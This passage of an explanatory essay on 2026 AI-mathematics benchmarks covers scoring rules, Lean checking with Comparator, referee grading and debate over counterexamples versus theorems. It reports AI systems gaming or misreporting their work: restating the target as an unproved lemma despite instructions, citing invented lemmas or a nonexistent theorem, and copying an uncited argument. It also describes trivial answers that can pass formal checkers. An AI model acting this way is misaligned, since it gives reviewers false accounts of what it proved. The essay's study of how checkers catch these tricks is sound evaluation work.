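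The hypergraph problem, the benchmark's first AI success, had a working verifier and a correct solution. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join more than two points. According to AI Beat's *when an ai writes the math paper* (2026), the task was to find large hypergraphs that avoid a certain kind of partition, which would improve the lower bounds on a sequence that Will Brian and Paul Larson had studied.

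### When a record counts as broken

Epoch AI counts a record problem as solved once anyone beats the initial record, by any margin. If the winning idea was a simple improvement everyone had overlooked, Epoch AI promises to explain this on the problem's page. It plans to keep testing models against the new record, but not as an official part of the benchmark. HorizonMath also accepts any strict improvement, and ranks solutions by how much they improve on the old record.

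This rule makes sense only if people have worked hard on the record, as one of HorizonMath's successes illustrates. The problem is to arrange 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes so that together they cover the smallest possible area. The mathematician Uri Keich had reached an area of about 0.1192, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced it by a further 4.9%, to 0.1091.

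It did so by submitting a program that starts from several promising arrangements, shifts blocks of triangles up and down, and keeps any change that reduces the area. Choosing the blocks well took some insight, but HorizonMath is supposed to exclude problems that numerical optimization can solve. A few pages of search code beat the record by 5%, so people had probably not put much effort into improving it before. Litt argues more generally that one can judge such results only afterward, by asking whether the solver did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power.

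*The Endless Exam* (2026) scores constructions by how much they improve at a given size and how their quality changes at larger sizes, rather than as a pass or a fail. Someone still has to decide how much a small improvement is worth.

### How many problems AI has solved

GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting has the best HorizonMath score, at 13 of 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 are calibration problems that people had already solved, so its score on the 103 unsolved problems is only 6 (about 6%). Four of those six are closed forms and two are improved records, so no model has found any of the new objects. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Fable models, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can now do.

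On July 31, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that AI had solved three problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, the latest explicit total. Epoch AI did not specify whether the three include the hypergraph problem, which it removed the same day. The Hadamard matrix brought the total to four on August 12, subject to Epoch AI's caveat about the human contribution. Including the problems that Epoch AI relabeled "human + AI" in September would raise the total further, but the change log does not give their number.

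## Benchmarks that accept a proof or a disproof

A benchmark that accepts only objects gives no credit for a proof that no such object exists. Another design fixes a statement in Lean and gives the same credit for proving it or its negation. In the earlier example of 100 falsifiable conjectures, 80 of them true, a perfect system would then score 100 instead of 20.

Equal credit for a proof or a disproof also means that a solver's score doesn't depend on whether the benchmark states a claim or its negation. For the odd covering problem, one list states that a system exists and another that none does, but a proof of either statement disproves the other.

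### AlphaProof Nexus and OEIS Open

AlphaProof Nexus is the Google DeepMind system that settled 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems in May 2026. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, explain how it works. The system starts from a Lean file that states the problem and has the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. Markers show which parts of the file it may change. For a yes-or-no question P, the file contains the claim

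answer ↔ P,

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The system replaces "answer" with True or False and then proves the claim, which proves or disproves P. As *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) points out, the markers keep the rest of the statement fixed.

In the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently. Each copy edits the file, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. The full version adds AlphaProof, a specialized prover that can fill a small gap or show that a proposed step is false. It also keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by plausibility, clarity and novelty to guide the search. The team ran the full version on all 353 statements and later found that the simplest version could prove the same nine. The team compared the two versions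 in detail on six of those nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them and about twice as expensive on the other four.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested AlphaProof Nexus on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes. They collected 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. An AI system translated these into Lean, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492. To catch bad translations, the team first required AlphaProof Nexus to prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%), and people confirmed that those 44 formal statements were correct.

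*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turns the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark for any language model. Each model gets Lean, a command line, a text editor and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Neither a more elaborate agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the results, but success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

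A high score on OEIS Open doesn't show that a model can solve problems mathematicians care about. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski used the Lean statements unchanged and thinks some are probably wrong. All the models faced the same mistakes, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many real conjectures they can settle.

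### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their 68-conjecture benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, partly in response to a lecture by Terence Tao at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". With a fixed list of problems, successes can be reported as a share of the total.

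Each model makes one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, other mathematical software and the same 476,000 papers, none later than 2022. In the first evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%), Problems 74 and 126. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none. Claude Fable 5 had settled 44% of the OEIS sample on a smaller budget, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which problems it covers.

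GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1 in the official run, but the result did not count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software that enforced the budget used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. At the actual prices, the disproof cost $405.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings. All their attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The table includes both.

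| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every attempt at Problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300, while every solution to the other three solved problems cost more. The official score of two therefore seems to reflect the budget more than luck. With a larger budget, luck would matter more, since Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to produce one solution. The 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

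By October 29, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), many of them through OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI lists solutions from the official runs separately from those it found in other attempts and those found by others. The distinction matters because the 25% includes any number of attempts by anyone at any cost, while a model's official score comes from one attempt per problem on a fixed budget.

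### How the checker blocks substitutions

FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof only if it passes the Lean tool Comparator. The submission must prove exactly the given statement or its negation, leave every definition in the statement unchanged, and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

A solver therefore can't submit Vinogradov's theorem in place of the weak Goldbach conjecture. A solver can work on an equivalent statement, for example by turning a conjecture into a polynomial equation or replacing "for every x there exists y" with a function, but the submission must also prove that the new statement implies the original. The rewording alone gets no credit.

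Tsoukalas and colleagues examined some of AlphaProof Nexus's best unfinished proofs and found that the system often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in a slightly different form, even when explicitly told not to. Other unfinished proofs relied on lemmas that the system had made up but described as established results. In both cases the lemma still contained a "sorry", so Lean did not accept the proof as complete.

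Even strict checkers can give different results for a few submissions. OEIS Open originally used another tool, SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures. When Adamczewski checked the same submissions with Comparator, the total fell to 144, because Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of computing resources.

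### Choosing the formal statement

The checker protects a statement only after someone has chosen it, and even a famous conjecture can have several reasonable versions. For n points in the plane, let ν(n) be the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that ν(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. At least two different statements could count as a disproof of the unit distance conjecture:

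- For every C > 0 there are arbitrarily large n with ν(n) > n^(1 + C/log log n).
- There exists δ > 0 such that there are arbitrarily large n with ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ).

The second statement is stronger because, for any C, C/log log n falls below δ once n is large enough. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean proof of the first statement, based on a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge. LeanEval, a public benchmark from the organization that develops Lean, requires a proof of the second, which OpenAI's model had proved in May. The first is the literal negation of Erdős's conjecture, so Alpöge's argument would get full credit on a benchmark that followed his wording, but none on LeanEval.

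The definition of distance matters too. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* specifies Euclidean distance because Lean's default distance between pairs of real numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. The conjecture would be trivially false under that default. For example, if 50 points lie on the segment from (0,0) to (0,1) and 50 on the segment from (1,0) to (1,1), every point on the first segment is exactly 1 away from every point on the second, which gives 2,500 pairs. In general, n points split evenly between the two segments give n²/4 pairs.

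One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled the question for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the system proved that the counterexample is valid. Green was available to correct the mistake, but a benchmark that used the real-valued statement would have given the first proof full credit.

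### Answers that only restate the question

In many problems the goal is to find a value or a set, so there is no definite statement to prove or disprove. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the problem with three conjectures, one for each value, but a complete answer then earns three points because it settles all three.

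The *Formal Conjectures* collection instead keeps such questions as they are and leaves a blank for the answer. In Lean, "Which n satisfy P(n)?" becomes

{n : P(n)} = ____,

where the left side is the set of all n that satisfy P(n). A solver can fill the blank with {n : P(n)} and prove the equation at once, because every set equals itself. The documentation for *Formal Conjectures* gives this example and warns that an answer with a valid proof doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Whether the answer is mathematically meaningful is, it adds, "outside of the scope of this repository".

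The collection used to put the blank, written "answer(sorry)", inside the statement. The current version described in *Formal Conjectures* gives the answer its own definition and labels the theorem with an attribute called "question". For "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?", the file first declares an answer, which must be a natural number, and then states that it is the smallest n satisfying P(n). The solver supplies the number and the proof separately. This makes it easy to see the answer, and to hide a known answer when testing a model.

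The separate definition also fixes the answer's type. Suppose the question is "1/2 × 2 = ?" and the answer could be any kind of number. Lean would then accept 0 as well as 1, because it rounds 1/2 down to 0 when it treats the numbers as natural numbers. If the file declares that the answer is a rational number, only 1 is correct.

But a solver could still define the answer as "the smallest n such that P(n)". Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, mathematicians or AI systems capable of real mathematical reasoning must judge whether the answer is meaningful. The maintainers inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand.

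Yes-or-no questions used to be written as "answer ↔ P", so a solver could in principle have filled in P as the answer and proved only the trivial P ↔ P. The new format prevents this because the file states P, and the solver proves P or its negation.

A benchmark can also require a particular form of answer, such as a number written in digits. The form is harder to specify when the answer is an infinite set. For example, a good answer to "Which odd primes are sums of two squares?" is "those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4", while "those that are sums of two squares" is useless. Both answers describe the set by a condition, so a rule that accepts only the first must specify which conditions are informative.

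### The cost of requiring formal proofs

A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, took 1.2 million lines of Lean. To write that much on FrontierMath Erdős's $300 budget, a model would have to produce 4,000 lines per dollar, even if it spent nothing on finding the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

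Lean can also run out of time while checking a proof. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* reports that this happened every time a system called h1 attempted Problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus had already solved.

The format also excludes problems that are hard to state. Adamczewski and Bloom require a conjecture to use definitions that are already in Mathlib or need only short additions, which favors subjects with simple objects. In *Formal Conjectures*, 62% of the statements are labeled "number theory", 31% "combinatorics", and only 2% "algebraic geometry". The collection's maintainers have written 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas to widen the range.

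Finally, some tasks may be impossible because the axioms can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, and Bloom's website already lists 12 Erdős problems that the standard axioms of set theory cannot fully settle. Still, this gap is much smaller than the one in benchmarks that accept only objects.

### What referees catch that Lean does not

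First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts read written proofs instead. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with ten problems that the contributors had solved in their own research but not published. Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, so an AI system's failure could not mean that the problem was impossible.

The organizers ran four AI systems themselves and received 39 solutions. Two or three of the thirty referees graded each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if a referee was confident that another expert could fix it without anyone having to review the correction.

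Based on the editors' decisions, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system, from a team led by ETH Zurich, solved six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five for a total of $117. A UCLA system built on the same model also solved five but cost $4,799.

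Lean would have caught some of the faults the referees found. One solution to Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, proved a weaker theorem than the one requested. Another deduced the answer from a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. That paper did not contain the theorem, which was essentially the problem itself. These faults closely resemble those in AlphaProof Nexus's unfinished proofs, and Comparator would have rejected both solutions without an expert having to read them.

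Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had answered in a 2025 paper. All three solutions that passed followed his argument. Two did not cite the paper, although both reused its labels and one adapted parts of it line by line. The referees passed them because the mathematics was correct, but the organizers write that they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. A Lean check would not have detected the copying. For open problems, a referee's reading can show that a new solution is mostly an adaptation of an old one.

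Referees can also judge whether an answer is informative. Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, meaning a description of something they count. Three systems each gave a different correct answer. The referees liked one best and found the other two slightly unnatural. They would have rejected an answer that merely restated the definition of the coefficients, even without a formal rule against it.

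They can also give credit for an incomplete answer. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it only for p up to 10^−46, and it may hold for every p up to 1/3. The ETH Zurich team's system proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Most values below 1/3 remain undecided, but the referees passed the work as correct and novel. A prove-or-disprove benchmark would give these results no credit unless one of them settled the chosen statement.

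But referees' judgments can be hard to reproduce. One solution to Problem 8 relied on an unproved claim that the referees thought was probably true, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Experts also have to review the solutions from every new system, while Comparator can check any number of submissions against the same statement.

Referees would have less work if they read only the proofs that Lean has accepted. In First Proof, they would not have had to read the 22 solutions that failed, but they would also have missed any correct proof that a system could not formalize. Bloom did something similar for FrontierMath Erdős. After Comparator had accepted GPT-6 Astra's solutions to five problems, he wrote informal explanations of them, so he could concentrate on the ideas without checking whether the proofs were correct.

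## Whether AI systems are better at counterexamples than at theorems

In early August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced ten new results, Gowers observed that language models had solved their most famous problems almost entirely "with counterexamples rather than proofs". He cited the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group and the multicolor Ramsey bound. He regards the last two as examples more than counterexamples, so the claim is really about constructions.

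The claim also covers only the best results. Gowers considered models "pretty good" at proving universal statements, but their strongest theorems had mostly not reached the level of their strongest counterexamples. He expected models to improve so quickly that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of that month.

### The cases behind the claim

#### Unit distances

If n points lie in a row with gaps of 1, n − 1 pairs are exactly one unit apart. Erdős knew that suitable square grids give slightly more such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grids. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted this conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the refutation took only a straightforward query to a chatbot. The proof relies on class field theory, a part of number theory with no obvious connection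 to points in the plane. OpenAI lists several papers that build on the proof, including one in which Bloom and three colleagues disprove another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

#### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so two different points can never land in the same place. On July 20, Levent Alpöge posted a map that sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

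- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0). Anyone can check the second claim by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, prompted the question and that Claude Fable did work leading to the map. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension above 2 but is still open in dimension 2. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*,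 thought it was probably the biggest conjecture so far in which AI had played a significant role.

#### A question of Grothendieck

A third counterexample from that summer, which Gowers did not mention, concerns group schemes. In a finite group of order m, meaning one with m elements, raising any element to the power m gives the identity. A group scheme is, roughly, a group defined by polynomial equations, and it also has an order. Schoof (2017) discusses Alexander Grothendieck's question of whether the same rule holds for group schemes in *Is a finite locally free group scheme killed by its order?* Some mathematicians had been proving the rule in more cases. For example, Torti proved it for a new class of group schemes in *Lagrange’s theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes*.

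On July 11, a colleague sent Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, a 12-page document in which OpenAI's model Sol disproved a rule about group schemes by giving a counterexample of order 4. Buzzard refused to read AI-generated mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Claude Fable produced one within four hours, and Buzzard took less than five minutes to check that its 1,076 lines compiled and stated the right theorem. He described this in a blog post that skybrian quotes at length in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

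#### OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that prompted Gowers's post include more theorems than constructions. The table sorts them by his test, though he himself classified only the non-sofic group and the Ramsey bound.

| Subject | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | An upper bound on the density of every packing in high dimensions | Theorem |
| Binary and spherical codes | An upper bound on the size of every code with a given minimum distance | Theorem |
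| Arithmetic circuits | A lower bound on the size of every formula for the permanent | Theorem |
| Quantum games | For every two-player game that the players cannot always win, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially | Theorem |
| Ehrhart's conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centroid is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it | Theorem |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a roughly closest point of a lattice is computationally hard | Unclear |
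| Sofic groups | A group that is not sofic | Construction |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Infinitely many different groups that share one von Neumann algebra, which the conjecture ruled out | Construction |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | Colorings of very many points without a one-colored triangle | Construction |
| Extremal graph theory | Counterexamples to two conjectures about how many edges a graph can have | Construction |

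Ehrhart's conjecture is a clear case of a theorem. In the plane, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has area 4.5, and its centroid (0, 0) is the only whole-number point inside it. The corresponding shape in every dimension was easy to find, and the hard part was proving that no other convex body with this property is larger. The result on the closest vector problem is harder to classify. It rules out every efficient algorithm (assuming P and NP differ), but such a proof usually works by constructing a translation from a problem already known to be hard.

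The list therefore has five theorems, four constructions and one unclear case. It looks lopsided only if one counts just the most famous results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), for example, called the non-sofic group the headline result.

### Gowers's explanation and his doubts about it

Gowers doubts that models are especially suited to existence statements, because almost all mathematical research, including work on universal theorems, involves searching for something that exists. He expects models to do well on problems where the best method is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, because they certainly have a great deal of mathematical knowledge and enough speed to make many failed attempts.

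Experts' reactions give this some support. Gowers reports that experts are often amazed at first, then realize that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it quite easily with the right small hint.

He then lists eight ways to look for an example and asks which of them suit a solver of this kind. Four seem to:

- trying standard examples one after another
- building an object in stages, so that each stage satisfies one more requirement
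- choosing an object at random, as Gluskin did
- showing that the objects without the property are so rare that most objects must have it

Three other methods depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress. A mathematician can leave the object unspecified and work out from an attempted proof which properties it needs, try to prove the opposite and study what goes wrong, or make a guess and repeatedly repair its defects. The remaining method is to combine standard examples by operations such as products and limits, and Gowers doesn't say which group it belongs to.

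The explanation is therefore about methods of search, and if it is right, models will find some kinds of example much more easily than others. Gowers says he has no scientific answer to whether it is right, and he finds the link between this style and counterexamples "less clear" than the style itself. He bases his view that models lack a "nose" for promising approaches on his own conversations with ChatGPT. It often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He thinks models may acquire this judgment within a year or two.

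The evidence on repeated attempts is mixed. Another mathematician used ChatGPT to refute the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns network flows and had been open for about 30 years. skybrian also quotes a reader's joking comment that the conversation consisted of telling the model to try again until it succeeded. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Erdős Problems 74 and 126. If luck mattered there, it was within each attempt, where the model could discard many ideas before submitting anything.

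Cost fits the explanation better. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten of its August solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. The estimate covers the tokens needed for those solutions, and OpenAI didn't report how many other problems the model failed to solve.

### Counts of proofs and disproofs

#### OEIS Open

The best available test is a fixed list of conjectures on which proofs and disproofs earn the same credit. Adamczewski reports the numbers of proofs and disproofs for a random sample of 100 conjectures from OEIS Open. Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 28 or 29 of them, depending on the setup, with about as many proofs as disproofs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 settled between 36 and 41, also with a fairly even split.

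A model that proves as many conjectures as it disproves may still be better at one than the other. Suppose it proves 20 of 100 conjectures and disproves another 20. If 50 of the conjectures are true, it has settled 40% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. If 75 are true, it has settled 27% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Nobody knows how many conjectures in the sample are true, because most are still unsettled. If more than half are, as seems likely for patterns that people thought worth recording, these models were better at settling false conjectures.

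Disproofs also seem to cost less than proofs. Adamczewski lists the most expensive solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 found. The top five, which cost between $86 and $130, are all proofs, and the top 23 consist of 17 proofs and 6 disproofs. If about half of all the solutions are disproofs, as in the sample, most of the disproofs must have been cheap. But part of the extra cost of proofs may come from writing long arguments in Lean.

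The most expensive disproof, at $56, was of a conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun. He proposed in 2013 that, for every n, the sequence 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3, … produces every possible remainder on division by n in fewer than 2(p − 1) terms, where p is the nth prime. This fails for n = 550,172, because the remainder 63,945 does not appear in the first 17,135,926 terms, and that number is at least 2(p − 1). A computer can refute a conjecture like this by checking more cases than a person is likely to try.

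#### Why direction is a poor guide to kind

Some disproofs on OEIS Open are theorems. One conjecture concerns numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13. The conjecture is that 150 such numbers, all greater than 1, form an arithmetic progression with a step of at most 2,025. Refuting it requires ruling out every such progression.

Take two primes with different last digits whose product is at most 150, such as 2 and 3. If neither divides the step, one of the 150 terms is divisible by both, which is not allowed. Applying this to several pairs shows that 2, 3, 5 and 7 must all divide the step, along with either 11 or 13. The step is therefore at least 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310, so no such progression exists. The database counts this as a disproof, although the solver produced no object.

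A proof may not involve a general argument. One conjecture on OEIS Open is that a particular number is divisible by 283,411², and the model proved it by calculation. Another was trivial because of a mistake in the Lean statement, which defined the second of two supposedly matching sequences as a copy of the first. Counts of proofs and disproofs are useful because anyone can reproduce them, but they can only roughly test a claim about constructions.

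#### The Erdős problems

Willems reports that on October 17, 2026, Bloom's database listed 336 problems as proved, 139 as disproved and 101 as solved in some other way, such as by finding a value. Disproofs are 29% of the problems that were either proved or disproved. These counts include decades of human work, so they are weak evidence about AI on its own.

Comparing the share of disproofs before and after AI use spread would be more informative. Willems records that 177 problems changed to resolved between September 2025 and October 2026, but his monthly totals do not separate proofs from disproofs. The underlying revisions are public, so someone could classify each result. Even then, the database does not reliably record which solutions came from AI. It also lags behind new results. It shows only one change to resolved between September 9 and October 17, so it did not yet include OpenAI's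 large October release.

Solvers have formalized 70% of the disproofs in Lean but only 54% of the proofs. AI systems now write much of the Lean code, so the gap might reflect a larger AI role in disproofs. It might equally be due to disproofs being shorter or more of the proofs being old.

#### OpenAI's October release

The October release is by far the largest set of AI results. Only 21% of its results are counterexamples, and most are general proofs. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the results came from a single prompt. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by proof and disproof.

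AI systems that could do little more than find counterexamples could not have produced such a release. But even with a large majority of proofs, they could still be better at refuting false conjectures than at proving true ones, for the same reason as on OEIS Open. If counterexamples could have settled only 10% of the problems OpenAI tried, a 21% share of counterexamples would be high. Nobody outside the company can check that percentage, because the full list of problems isn't known.

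### The Riemann hypothesis and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The comparison at the center of Gowers's claim held for less than four months. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a universal statement, so once proved it is a theorem on any reasonable definition. It is also the most famous result that AI has helped to prove. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, another theorem, followed three days later.

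Constructions also continued. According to Williams, the stronger Navier–Stokes result came on the same day as the Riemann proof. On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The conjecture concerns polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons and polyhedra. To get from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner, you walk along three edges, and in d dimensions you need d edges, while the cube has 2d flat sides. The conjecture was:

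there exists a polynomial p such that, for every polytope with n sides, at most p(n) edges separate any two corners.

Refuting the conjecture requires polytopes with corners farther apart than any polynomial bound allows. The polynomial only sets the distance to exceed, so the refutation is a construction. November's most prominent results therefore include two theorems and two constructions, and one can no longer say that AI's best theorems are weaker than its best counterexamples.

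Gowers's explanation may still hold, because a human guided the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that an important idea late in the argument came from Claude. Torres describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Gowers thought models were bad at choosing where to look, and here a person did at least part of that.

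He also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about sets without three points in a line, would convince him that models had overcome this weakness. The method of that solution was completely unexpected, and other mathematicians quickly learned to use it. The Riemann proof can't yet be judged by this standard because it ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary mathematical language, and mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas.

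### Other explanations for the early pattern

Even if the pattern of summer 2026 was real, it may have had little to do with how models search. One possible cause is that some benchmarks accept only constructions. This can explain a surplus of constructions on those benchmarks, but not the famous cases. OpenAI found its disproof of the unit distance conjecture while testing a model on open research problems in general, and five of its ten August results were theorems, which those benchmarks could not have accepted.

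In early 2026, people may also have noticed correct counterexamples sooner than equally good proofs because counterexamples were easier to check. Alpöge's map fits in one post on X, and other mathematicians confirmed it almost at once. A long proof in ordinary language could wait months for a reader, especially if experts share Buzzard's refusal to read AI-generated arguments. Better tools for writing proofs in Lean have since reduced the advantage of counterexamples, which may be one reason theorems caught up.

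Another explanation is that a high proportion of the conjectures mathematicians have left open are false. Suppose they start with 80 true conjectures and 20 false ones, then prove 60 of the true ones and refute 5 of the false ones. Of the 35 that remain, 15 are false, which is 43%, up from 20% at the start. An AI system that settles one in five of each kind would produce four proofs and three disproofs, even though it is equally good at both.

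Mathematicians would leave such a list behind if they spent most of their effort on proofs. Work on Grothendieck's question shows signs of this, since Torti and others worked on positive cases while a counterexample of order 4 had yet to be found. One of Buzzard's colleagues concluded from the short counterexample that people had not thought about the question enough. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on it, disagreed. Neglect also can't explain all of the other cases. The mathematician who posted the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans counterexample had spent many weeks trying to prove and disprove the conjecture, and Gowers had looked for the right kind of Ramsey construction long before OpenAI's model found one.

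Publicity almost certainly contributed. "A famous conjecture is false" is easy to report, and readers can see the Jacobian counterexample for themselves. Better bounds on binary codes are harder to explain, even when specialists value them as highly. Because Gowers's claim is about the most famous results, any bias in what becomes famous affects it. The October release is less vulnerable to this bias because OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Most of them were proofs.

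### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A test to separate these explanations would need problems whose answers are known but unpublished, like those in First Proof. Half the conjectures would be true and half false, with the two halves matched by field, age and how many people had worked on them. Every model would get the same budget and could submit either a proof or a disproof, and the organizers would publish the failures too. This would remove the effects of publicity, one-sided formats and an unknown share of false conjectures.

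If models still settled more of the false conjectures, the reason might be that false conjectures are easier for everyone. The organizers could test this by giving the same problems to mathematicians who don't know the answers and asking them to spend equal time trying to prove and disprove each one. If the mathematicians also did better on the false conjectures, the early AI results would mostly reflect people's choice not to look for counterexamples. If only the models did better on them, that would suggest a real difference in ability.

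Gowers's explanation leads to a more specific prediction, and testing it requires sorting the solutions by method of search as well as by kind. Models should do best when standard, random or generic examples work, and worst when finding the object means repeatedly working out why a candidate fails and fixing it. They should also do better on proofs that combine known techniques than on proofs that require a long series of good choices. If models did equally well whatever the method, but still better on constructions than on theorems, the explanation would be wrong.

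This test is hard to run on the strongest models, because an idea that looks original may come from a paper in their training data. Gowers therefore suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen little of the mathematical literature, and looking at what the problems they solve have in common. He also suggests training a model with penalties for exploring too many dead ends or taking an answer from the literature. If that model solved problems that others of similar strength could not, that would be evidence that wasteful search had limited the others.

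## From solved problems to a score

OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 and 372 in October. These numbers measure output, but they are not scores, because ten solved problems could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. Before adding up results, evaluators need to know which problems the system tried, which results count as separate, and how many attempts each result took.

### The number of problems tried

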